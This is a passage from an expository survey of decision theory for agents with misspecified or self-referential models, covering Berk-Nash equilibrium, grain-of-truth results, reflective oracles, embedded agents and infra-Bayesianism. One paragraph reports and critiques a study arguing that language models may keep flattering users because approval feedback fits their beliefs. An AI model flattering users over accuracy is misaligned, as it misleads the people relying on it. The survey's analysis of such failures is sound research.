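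If the monopolist always charges 2, its best-fitting hypothesis is a = 40 and b = 3. Under this hypothesis it would sell 10 units at a price of 10 and earn 100, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, the low price earns more under all of its best-fitting hypotheses. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, under which both prices earn about 66.7. The monopolist therefore keeps occasionally charging 10, which actually earns much less, and more data doesn't correct the mistake. This happens even though its customers don't respond to its policy. The mistake costs it only about 2% of its revenue.

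The definition also fits the Newcomb bandit if we take the truth at each policy to be the rewards that policy brings about. For the agent that assumes each action has a fixed average reward, always two-boxing is an equilibrium, because it earns 5 and the agent can believe that one-boxing would earn 0. Always one-boxing is also an equilibrium if the agent believes that two-boxing would earn no more than 10. If the agent keeps trying both actions, it learns that two-boxing would earn 15, and only always two-boxing remains an equilibrium. This matches the earlier result that a learner can settle on a weakly ratifiable policy if it stops exploring, but not if it has accurate estimates for every action.

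For any single policy, some hypothesis in this model fits the data perfectly. An agent that has always behaved the same way therefore has no evidence that its model leaves anything out. It can find the error only by comparing rounds in which it followed different policies.

*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) applies the same idea to an agent that doesn't know its MDP's transition probabilities. The weights now depend on how often the agent's strategy leads it to each state and action. In one example, a worker doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new ones are scarce. Because she tends to search in bad times, she becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low.

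An impatient learner's steady behaviour matches a Berk–Nash equilibrium. For a patient learner, Esponda and Pouzo also require that the agent believes it has nothing left to learn, because an agent that expects its beliefs to change may have a different best action from one with fixed beliefs. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) extends the proof that an equilibrium exists from finite MDPs to many with infinitely many states and actions. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) gives an algorithm that converged to the best-fitting model in numerical tests, though that model is still false if every model available to the agent is false.

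*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that only the outside analyst in this theory considers that a model might be wrong. The players never do, even when their data contradict every hypothesis they have. The gambler with the fair coin is in this position after 1,000 tosses, when an ordinary statistical test would reject both of its hypotheses.

### Learners that lock in or never settle

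*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what happens to a learner with two actions and two hypotheses. The learner uses Thompson sampling. In each round it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if that hypothesis were true. When the hypotheses recommend different actions, there are three possible patterns. In the examples below, the true average rewards are 1 for the first action and 2 for the second, with the same amount of random noise for both. Hypothesis A always recommends the first action, and hypothesis B always recommends the second.

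| Pattern | Rewards under A | Rewards under B | Long-run belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 | A or B, by chance |
| Uniform dominance | 3 and 0 | 0.5 and 1.5 | B |
| Self-defeating | 3 and 2 | 1 and 4 | Never settles |

In the self-confirming case, each hypothesis is right about the action it recommends and wrong about the other. If early results happen to favour A, the learner can settle on the action A recommends and lose 1 per round for ever. Under uniform dominance, B is wrong about both rewards but closer than A on both, so the learner ends up taking the better action. In the self-defeating case, each hypothesis overrates the action it recommends, so taking that action produces evidence for the other hypothesis. In the long run, the learner takes each action half the time and loses 0.5 per round on average.

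The self-defeating learner has no fixed long-run belief, so Berk-Nash equilibrium doesn't describe it. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) offer a broader concept that can cover learners that never settle. They start with all available actions, keep only those that are optimal under some belief that best fits data from actions in the current set, and repeat until the set stops shrinking. They show that every action a learner takes infinitely often is in the final set. Both of the monopolist's prices are in it, since each looks better after the monopolist has collected data only from the other.

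*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It argues that a model that can't distinguish users' approval from accuracy may keep flattering users, because the feedback it gets for flattery fits its beliefs. The paper describes such failures as "structural necessities" and reports supporting experiments on six model families. But the theorem doesn't show that these failures are necessary, because it limits which behaviours can persist without implying that every behaviour that can persist will occur. It also assumes a learner whose beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting hypotheses in a fixed set, and it isn't clear how well this describes a language model.

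### Two separate problems

A misspecified model and a policy-dependent environment often occur together, as in the settings Aryal and colleagues discuss, but either can occur without the other.

| | Environment ignores the policy | Environment responds to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | A maze the agent has fully mapped | The Newcomb bandit with known payoff formulas |
| Misspecified model | The fair coin with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.6 | The Newcomb bandit with assumed fixed rewards |

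A better decision theory won't help the gambler with the fair coin, because causal, evidential and functional decision theory all recommend paying 0.55 for a bet that the agent believes is worth 0.6. The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem even when the agent knows both payoff formulas, so a better model won't settle the disagreement.

Esponda and Pouzo's example of monetary policy shows that correcting a model can leave behaviour unchanged. A government chooses a rate of inflation, and the public forecasts that rate correctly. With illustrative numbers, and leaving out random shocks, unemployment is

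5 − 0.5 × (inflation − forecast)

The government wants to minimise the square of unemployment plus the square of inflation. Since the public always forecasts inflation correctly, unemployment is 5 under every policy, so zero inflation is best and gives a total of 25. But if the public expects zero inflation, the government can reduce unemployment by creating some inflation. It stops having a reason to change its policy only when inflation is 2.5, which gives a total of 31.25.

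The government in the example believes that unemployment depends on inflation itself, when only unexpected inflation matters. Esponda and Pouzo show that the equilibrium would be the same even if the government understood the public's role, because its simpler model fits the data perfectly for any fixed public forecast. With either model, the government ends up with the same unnecessary inflation as long as it takes the current forecast as given and chooses the best reply to it. To do better, it would have to compare policies while accounting for the forecast each one leads to.

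The two problems occur together in the fixed-reward model of the Newcomb bandit, which is wrong because the environment responds to the policy. Adding p to the model corrects this error but does not settle which decision theory to use.

### When an approximate model is enough

Ordinary methods can still work well with a misspecified model if the agent's predictions are accurate enough. If its prediction for each action is within ε of that action's true average reward, the action with the highest predicted reward is at most 2ε worse than the best one. But Berk's theorem doesn't guarantee this accuracy, and an agent can be badly wrong about actions it rarely or never takes.

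Errors matter only when they change a choice. The agent that puts the chance of heads at 0.6 chooses correctly at any price below 0.5 or above 0.6. If prices vary at random between 0 and 1, its error costs it 0.005 per toss on average, while a perfectly informed agent would make 0.125. But a bookmaker who knew what the agent believed could always charge 0.59, and the agent would lose an average of 0.09 per toss. A model that is adequate when prices are independent of the agent can therefore be costly when somebody sets them in response to its beliefs.

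A false model can even lead to the best possible choice. Esponda and Pouzo compare two models held by a worker who doesn't realise that the marginal tax rate rises with income. Suppose income equals effort x plus a random shock, the tax on income z is z²/200, and effort costs the worker x²/200. Under the first model, the tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. The best fit gives the correct expected marginal rate at the worker's level of effort, so the worker chooses the best level, 50. Under the second model, the tax is just a constant share of income. The worker mistakes the average rate for the marginal rate, which is twice as high, and chooses about 67. The worker's expected payoff after tax and the cost of effort is then about 22 instead of 25, leaving out the extra expected tax due to the shock.

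The first model works because it correctly predicts the effect of a small change in effort. In the Newcomb bandit, the agent needs to predict the effect of a change in its policy, and a rough estimate is again enough. If the agent believes that the chance of a full box rises by k for each unit increase in p, it expects the policy's value to rise by 10k − 5 per unit. The true k is 1, but any estimate above one half leads the agent to one-box. A model that leaves out p in effect sets k to zero, so the agent two-boxes.

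## Can agents that predict one another all be right?

A rough model can be enough when an agent only has to know how its own policy affects its reward. But it may also have to predict other agents in detail while they are trying to predict it. Each agent's actions then depend on what it expects the others to do. To include such opponents, an agent's prior has to include agents about as complex as the agent itself. Game theorists say that an agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other agents actually use.

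### A regress between two Bayesian agents

Suppose two agents play matching pennies repeatedly. In each round, both show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins one if they differ. Each agent has a prior over the other's policies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best reply.

The matcher initially assigns 60% probability to its opponent always showing heads and 40% to its opponent always showing tails. One best policy is to show heads first and then copy the opponent's last move. For the mismatcher's prior to have a grain of truth, it must include this copying policy. Suppose the mismatcher assigns 50% to copying and 25% each to always heads and always tails.

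The mismatcher now expects heads in the first round with probability 75%, so it shows tails. When it sees heads, it concludes that its opponent is probably the copier. A copier would repeat the mismatcher's tails next, so the mismatcher shows heads, and it keeps alternating because that beats a copier every time. But neither of the matcher's hypotheses allows for an opponent that alternates, so both are ruled out after two rounds, when the matcher has seen tails and then heads.

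The matcher could add the alternating policy to its prior with a probability of 50% and halve the probabilities of the other two. It would then expect tails in the first round with probability 70%, so it would open with tails instead of heads, which the mismatcher had not allowed for. Each repair to one agent's prior can change that agent's best reply, which leaves a new gap in the other's prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for Bayesian agents in general. To escape the loop, the agents need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best replies computed from that set.

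### What a grain of truth guarantees

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever, discount future payoffs, know their own payoffs and see every move. They proved that if each player's prior has a grain of truth, the players eventually predict the future course of the game accurately, and their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

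The prediction result follows from the earlier limit on a Bayesian forecaster's total score. If a player gives its opponent's true strategy a prior probability of 1/1,000, the player's total score is at most about 6.9 higher than that of a forecaster who knew the strategy, however long the game lasts, so large errors must eventually stop. Each player then plays a best reply to nearly correct beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about situations that never arise, but Kalai and Lehrer show that some Nash equilibrium produces almost the same play.

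The equilibrium may be a bad one, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The guarantee also depends on the infinite horizon. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that when the game is long but finite, the same condition does not imply approximate Nash play. They call the condition a "coordination assumption" on beliefs and optimal strategies, a fair description because each player's prior has to fit what the other player does based on its own prior.

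### Why a broad prior is not enough

Matching pennies also shows why a grain of truth is hard to obtain. If both agents could predict each other's next move with certainty, both would win every round, which is impossible. They can both be right only if each plays heads at random half the time and expects the other to do the same. But an agent that maximises its expected reward is willing to randomise only if it thinks both moves are equally good. If it thinks its opponent is even slightly more likely to play heads, it makes a definite move, which a good enough predictor can exploit.

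In 1997, the economist John Nachbar developed this kind of tension into an impossibility theorem. Roughly, suppose that each player can learn to predict a varied set of opposing strategies, and that the two players' sets are equally varied. In many repeated games, at least one player's best reply will be outside the set that its opponent can learn to predict. So players can't get a grain of truth just by considering equally varied sets of strategies, though they do have one if they both start out expecting the same equilibrium.

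Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, instead assume that players are uncertain about their opponents' payoffs. They show that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent observes the action and may change its next move, which makes the prediction wrong. The predicted probability of a move therefore differs substantially from the true one in a positive fraction of rounds. They add that this can happen even in very simple games, and that the players in them almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

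This is compatible with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because uncertainty about payoffs can remove the grain of truth. If an opponent's payoffs could lie anywhere in a continuous range, a prior may have to cover so many possible strategies that the opponent's exact strategy gets zero probability.

### An oracle for programs that consult it

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large set of hypotheses that contains its own best replies. They used a reflective oracle, a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had described a year earlier.

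In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. These questions usually concern programs that cannot consult the oracle, but a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 on this input greater than p?", where p can be any fraction. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

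The random answers prevent contradictions. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies:

| Oracle's answer | Program's probability of outputting 1 | Is the answer allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0 | No, because 0 is below ½ |
| Always no | 1 | No, because 1 is above ½ |
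| Yes half the time | ½ | Yes, because the two are equal |

With a threshold of 0.9, the oracle would have to answer yes one time in ten, and the program would output 1 nine times in ten. The program resembles the road builders for whom no map was correct, except that they could read the map's exact probability and the program receives only a yes or a no. Because that answer can be random, the program's behaviour can settle at ½ when the threshold is ½.

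Some programs run forever without any output. The oracle may treat the missing probability as split between 0 and 1 in any proportion. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies all these conditions for every program at once.

### A prior that contains its own users

With a reflective oracle, the construction of the prior takes four steps:

1. The hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. Each gets a positive prior probability.
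2. A program can find the probabilities in any of these environments by asking the oracle repeatedly. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions locate a probability to within about 1/1,000. The program can therefore work out what the whole prior predicts.
3. To choose between two actions with values between 0 and 1, an agent can ask about a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ plus half the difference in value. A yes means that the first action is at least as good. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent then picks at random.
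4. The agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so an environment that contains it was already among the hypotheses in step 1.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that a Bayesian agent with any prior that a program can approximate from below has a grain of truth, even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents "of equal power".

In a single round of matching pennies, each agent asks the oracle which move is better against the other agent. If the answers led the matcher to favour heads, the mismatcher would show tails, and the matcher would then do better with tails. The only consistent answers make each agent show heads half the time. This randomness, which a Nash equilibrium requires here, comes from how the oracle answers when both moves have equal value.

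No computer can run these agents exactly. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the correct answer. In general, though, nobody can tell when the guesses have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this approach and proves a grain-of-truth result for agents that use Thompson sampling. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

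The construction answers one of Demski and Garrabrant's two reasons for doubting that an embedded agent's prior contains the truth. It shows that self-reference alone doesn't make a true hypothesis impossible. It doesn't help an agent that is too small to store or evaluate its hypotheses. The agents must also share an oracle, which is a form of coordination. In the coordination game, "both choose a" and "both choose b" are each self-consistent, so two agents with different oracles could expect different outcomes and both be wrong.

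### Agents that predict their own actions

An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and chooses its policy from outside them. The embedded Bayesian agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose have hypotheses about entire universes. A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its observations. Let h be the history so far, a the agent's next action, e the observation that follows and w the agent's current probability for each hypothesis. The two kinds of agent predict e as follows, where ν is an environment:

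Ordinary: P(e | h, a) = Σ over ν of w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

Embedded: P(e | h, a) = Σ over λ of w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

In the embedded formula, the weights w depend on the action a, because an action is evidence about which universe the agent is in. This matters when other agents resemble the agent, perhaps because they share a base model or have arrived at the same solution to a problem. An embedded agent that sees itself cooperate then has evidence that they will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent if its prior treats its policy and its environment as independent.

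A prior that allows for similarity can also speed up learning. Suppose a policy has prior probability 1/1,000, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the other player is its copy. The universe in which both follow that policy then has a probability of about 1/10,000, and the agent's total prediction loss there is at most about 9.2. If the agent treated the two policies as independent, the probability would be 1/1,000,000 and the bound would be about 13.8. These are upper bounds, so the actual losses may not differ. But averaged over the agent's prior, the predictions that allow for similarity are never worse.

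### How two copies come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical embedded agents with γ = 0. As before, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. The agents don't know that they are copies. Each assigns a prior probability of α to their being copies and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same distribution as its own.

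Let b be an agent's current probability that the other is a copy. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 whatever the other does. But the agent's estimate of the other's chance of cooperating is higher by b if it cooperates than if it defects, which raises its expected payoff by 2b. It therefore cooperates when b is above one half.

At first both agents defect, but matching moves are evidence that they are copies. If m is the chance that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far, then

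b = α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

Suppose, for example, that α = 0.1, 5% of policies always defect against a defector, and half of the rest stop defecting in each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability b of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.175 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.279 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.397 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | Cooperate |

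Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But if α were 0.04, b would never rise above about 0.45, and they would always defect. The agents' predictions become accurate in both cases, so the prior alone determines whether they earn 2 or 1 per round.

Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, since the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a standard simplicity prior, which gives more probability to universes with shorter programs, always links the agent's policy to its environment to some extent. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the proof doesn't show that the link is strong enough for cooperation in any particular game.

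### Embedded equilibria

For games with visible moves and known payoffs, Meulemans and colleagues prove an analogue of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. If embedded agents' priors have a grain of truth and give every finite history positive probability, the agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs about the universe, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

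The beliefs must also cover actions that the agent never takes. If the agent is certain to cooperate, the probability that the other agent cooperates given that the first defects is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues define this probability as a limit as the chance of defection, ε, goes to zero. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Then if the agent defects, the other does too, however small ε is, so the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If the agent instead defects alone with probability ε, it gets 3 by defecting. The agent correctly predicts mutual cooperation with either set of beliefs, but it has a reason to keep cooperating only with the first.

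A stricter version, called an embedded equilibrium, requires all the agents to share one set of assumptions about how one agent's deviation relates to the others' behaviour. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under some set of these assumptions. Mutual cooperation between twins is also an embedded equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. If all the agents start with the same prior, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium.

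These results are much less informative when agents don't know how rewards work or can't see everything that happens. In that setting, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that any change to its behaviour would be catastrophic, so it never changes its behaviour and never finds out that the belief is false. Reaching such an equilibrium is therefore no evidence that agents have chosen well.

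The difference between embedded and ordinary agents also shrinks in this setting. An ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to cooperate with its twin if it considers the hypothesis that the environment copies its moves. If it gives this hypothesis a prior probability of α, it starts to cooperate under the same condition as the embedded agent. It is wrong about why the moves match, since its move doesn't cause its twin's, but nothing it observes reveals the mistake.

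### Planning with a model of oneself

An exact best reply requires planning over an infinite future. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also study agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use their self-model to predict what they will do after that. As the self-model learns to predict a policy that already plans ahead, the agents effectively plan further into the future.

Their proof that this process reaches nearly optimal planning requires what they call the sensibly off-policy condition. The condition concerns the shortfall in value, by the agent's own beliefs, from acting as its self-model predicts rather than optimally. On average, the shortfall after any action the agent might take must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action it does take. With γ = 0.9, an unusual action can increase the shortfall by at most about 11%. Without this limit, the agent could avoid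 an unfamiliar action that would be good if followed by sensible behaviour, because its self-model predicts that it would behave badly afterwards.

The condition can fail even when the prior has a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment and a simplicity prior for which an agent with any fixed planning depth never reaches a best reply. This disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that all reasonable sets of hypotheses satisfy the condition. Agents that plan increasingly far ahead, with shrinking errors, converge without the condition.

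Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative to the reflective oracle that answers questions only about the predictions of one shared prior. It ignores programs that run forever instead of assigning them an output, but every agent must use the same prior and can plan only approximately. All of these results are supported by proofs and worked examples, not experiments. Kundu and colleagues tested a related behaviour and found that language models cooperate more with similar counterparts, but they did not test whether agents with a grain of truth converge as the theorems predict.

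### The choice that accurate beliefs leave open

Meulemans and colleagues give their agents a form of evidential decision theory, partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation and partly because current AI models also predict by conditioning on what has happened. The grain of truth doesn't require this choice. An agent with the same prior could use causal decision theory, but it would then always defect in the prisoner's dilemma above.

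Even with evidential decision theory, agents with different priors can act differently and both be right. Suppose an embedded agent with γ = 0 has always two-boxed in the Newcomb bandit and now considers three universes:

- It one-boxes from now on, and the predictor foresees this and fills the box.
- It two-boxes 99% of the time and otherwise one-boxes at random, so the box is full 1% of the time.
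- It always two-boxes, and the box is always empty.

Suppose an agent's prior gives a probability of 10% to the universe with random one-boxing and 1% to the universe with a lasting switch. One-boxing is then strong evidence for the switch, so the agent values one-boxing at about 9.1 and two-boxing at about 5. It switches and earns 10 per round. If the prior gives the switch only 0.01%, one-boxing is more likely to be a random lapse that the predictor didn't expect. The agent then values one-boxing at about 1 and keeps two-boxing for 5 per round. Both priors include the universe that their agent ends up in, and both agents come to predict their own actions and rewards correctly.

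A causal agent would two-box with either prior and then keep finding the box empty, which would confirm its expectation that the box is almost never full.

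## Does worst-case reasoning repair the failures?

An agent that is too small to hold a complete hypothesis about its world may be unable to include a grain of truth in its prior. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, lets a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. Aryal and colleagues present the theory as an answer to both misspecified models and policy-dependent environments, but different parts of the theory address the two problems.

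### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary hypothesis gives a definite probability to every outcome. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real distribution is always in the set. For example, the hypothesis "every second digit in this sequence is a zero" is the set of all distributions in which that holds. An agent can use this hypothesis without any idea of what produces the other digits. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects will move but can only narrow down what people will do to a range of possibilities.

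The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of a set, which makes its uncertainty Knightian. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People usually value a bet on the second urn less than a bet on the first, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red explains this, because if red has a chance below one half, black has a chance above it. Suppose instead that a person considers every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 possible for the second urn and values each bet by its worst case. A bet that pays $100 is then worth $40 on either colour, compared with $50 for the first urn.

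The lower expectation of a policy is its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. Adding mixtures of distributions already in the set doesn't change the lower expectation, because the expected reward of a mixture lies between those of its parts. A program therefore only has to store the corners of the set, such as 0.4 and 0.6.

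In the earlier example of the fair coin, a Bayesian agent became almost certain that the chance of heads was 0.6. An infra-Bayesian agent could instead have the single hypothesis that the chance is between 0.2 and 0.6. This hypothesis is true, but because the agent reasons from the worst case, it buys bets on heads only at prices below 0.2 and so turns down favorable bets at prices between 0.2 and 0.5.

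| Agent | Average gain per toss, prices random between 0 and 1 | Average gain per toss, price always 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the coin is fair | 0.125 | 0 |
| Bayesian, certain of 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| Worst case from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.08 | 0 |

A bookmaker who knows what the worst-case agent believes can't make it lose money on average. To stay safe, the agent refuses good bets, and at random prices it earns less than the Bayesian. It is safe only because its set of probabilities contains the true one. If the set ran from 0.55 to 0.6, the agent would buy at 0.54 and lose an average of 0.04 per toss. So the theory still needs a form of realizability, but a much weaker one, because a hypothesis can be vague and still be true.

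### Branches that did not happen

If the agent learns from an observation by updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, it discards the information about how well each distribution predicted the observation. It may also abandon a plan that was best by its own standard.

Suppose an agent will see a green or a red light, each with probability one half. On green it chooses between a safe and a risky action. On red it has no choice to make. Two models are possible:

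| | Reward on red | Safe action on green | Risky action on green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Before the light appears, a plan to play safe is worth 0.7 under A and 0.2 under B, so its worst case is 0.2. A plan to take the risk is worth 0.5 under A and 0.4 under B, so its worst case is 0.4. The agent therefore plans to take the risk. If the light turns green and the agent now considers only the green case, the safe action is worth 0.4 for certain and the risky one could be worth 0, so the agent abandons its plan and plays safe.

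Infra-Bayesianism prevents this reversal by attaching two numbers to each distribution μ. An affine measure has a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a reward function f at

λ · E_μ[f] + b

Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and let g be the total reward of a history. The update then changes each affine measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L) · g])

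The first part keeps only the histories that fit the observation. The second adds the expected reward of the histories that the observation has ruled out. Both models in the example start with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. After the agent observes green, each model keeps half of its probability. Model A's offset rises to 0.5, because red had a probability of one half and would have given a reward of 1. Model B's offset stays at 0.

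| | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.4 |
| Worst case | 0.2 | 0.4 |

These are the values from before the light appeared, so the agent sticks to its plan. A last step rescales the set so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. Here it doubles every number, so the worst cases become 0.4 and 0.8.

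If model A had given green a probability of 0.9 and model B 0.1, the first part of A's measure would have kept 0.9 of its weight and the first part of B's would have kept 0.1, so the update also reflects which model predicted better. When the agent averages over its models with prior weights instead of taking the worst case, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four two-armed bandits, where their agent and an ordinary Bayesian agent made identical choices when given the same random numbers.

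After green, an agent that keeps to the plan takes an action that might get no reward, partly because a red light would have led to high reward under model A. The agent is like Alice, who hides a low card to protect the high card she might have drawn, and the same objection applies to it. The agent must also be able to work out what the ruled-out branches would have been worth, and the update rule doesn't specify how.

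### Newcomb's problem and unlimited reward

The agent can also use a set of models to represent a predictor it can't simulate. In the Newcomb bandit, suppose the opaque box is full in one model and empty in the other. If the agent evaluates each action by its worst case over both models, one-boxing is worth 0 and two-boxing is worth 5. The agent therefore two-boxes, so worst-case reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem.

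Infra-Bayesians add the Nirvana trick, which assigns infinite reward to any outcome that contradicts the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a full box means that the predictor expected one-boxing, so two-boxing in front of a full box contradicts the prediction.

| | Box full | Box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | Unlimited | 10 |
| Two-box | Unlimited | 5 | 5 |

An unlimited reward can never be the worst case, so the agent ignores the contradictory combinations and one-boxes. This method assumes the agent's policy is deterministic. An agent that one-boxed 90% of the time would sometimes contradict whichever prediction was made, so its value would be unlimited under both models.

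One objection is that this is evidential decision theory in another form. For this problem the objection is correct. An evidential agent that gives wrong predictions a probability of zero also compares 10 with 5, so the two theories agree for the same reason. They differ once the agent has observed something. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for 1, and on heads it pays the agent 10 if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. After seeing the coin land tails, an evidential agent compares −1 with 0 and refuses to pay.

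An infra-Bayesian agent has one model in which the predictor expects it to pay and another in which the predictor expects it to refuse. After tails, the first model has an offset of 5, from the half chance of winning 10 on heads, and the second has an offset of 0. Each action contradicts the model that predicts the other, so paying is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, under the first model, and refusing is worth 0, under the second. The agent therefore pays, as an updateless agent would.

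A stronger objection is that the designer supplies the answer the device is supposed to produce. Someone has to decide which combinations count as contradictions, and that person could just as well have excluded them directly. Supporters of the theory reply that the infinite reward is a detail, because a later version gives contradictory branches zero probability. This reply concedes most of the objection, because in both versions the hypothesis already includes how the prediction depends on the policy, and the decision rule then applies it.

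Supporters also argue that critics should compare learning agents, not agents that already know how the predictor works. An ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in a repeated Newcomblike game, but they say an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it under a condition called pseudocausality. They use the term "infra-Bayesian learner" for any learner that meets a certain standard, not for a particular program.

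### Situations that never occur

Pseudocausality requires that the environment not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem violates it, because whether the second box is full depends on what the agent would do on seeing it full. With the payoffs of the Newcomb bandit, three of the agent's policies compare as follows:

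| Policy | Predictor expects one-boxing on a full box | Predictor expects two-boxing on a full box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Always two-box | Unlimited | 5 | 5 |
| Always one-box | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first policy is the best and earns 10, but the agent rates it no higher than always two-boxing. This is because of the first row, where the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction, and no unlimited reward removes this case from the comparison.

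Noise can repair this. Suppose the box is in the wrong state with probability ε. If the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing, the box is full with probability ε, and the agent then one-boxes. This contradicts the prediction, so the expected payoff in this case is unlimited and it cannot be the worst case. The worst-case payoffs are then 10 − 5ε for the first policy and 5 + 10ε for always two-boxing. With ε = 0.01 these are 9.95 and 5.1, so the agent correctly chooses the first policy. A real program would probably need a large finite bonus instead of an unlimited one, and the bonus has to grow as the noise shrinks. At ε = 0.01 it must be above 500.

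The theory handles some problems of this kind correctly, such as the car that other drivers cut in front of only if they expect it to give way. A car that refuses earns 10 if they expect refusal. If they expect it to give way, they cut in, but its refusal contradicts their prediction, so this case doesn't lower its worst case below 10. A car that gives way has a worst case of 5. The infra-Bayesian car therefore refuses, which is the best policy, even though nobody ever cuts in. The theory goes wrong in the transparent boxes because a mistaken prediction there both hurts the agent and keeps it from seeing evidence of the mistake.

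Supporters of infra-Bayesianism tend to think that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in the cases where infra-Bayesianism fails. A learner must drop a hypothesis once it sees something the hypothesis rules out. If an agent is certain that the box will be empty and then finds it full, it has learned that its hypothesis was false and has no reason to keep following the policy that hypothesis recommended. Critics answer that a good learner should handle these cases too. The supporters' argument is persuasive for an agent that has to find out how the predictor works, but weaker for a program whose developer knows that others will read the code, since the developer can write in the better policy.

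### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start and learns nothing. It compares a grid of policies and correctly one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. They report that the same approach finds the best policy in Asymmetric Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

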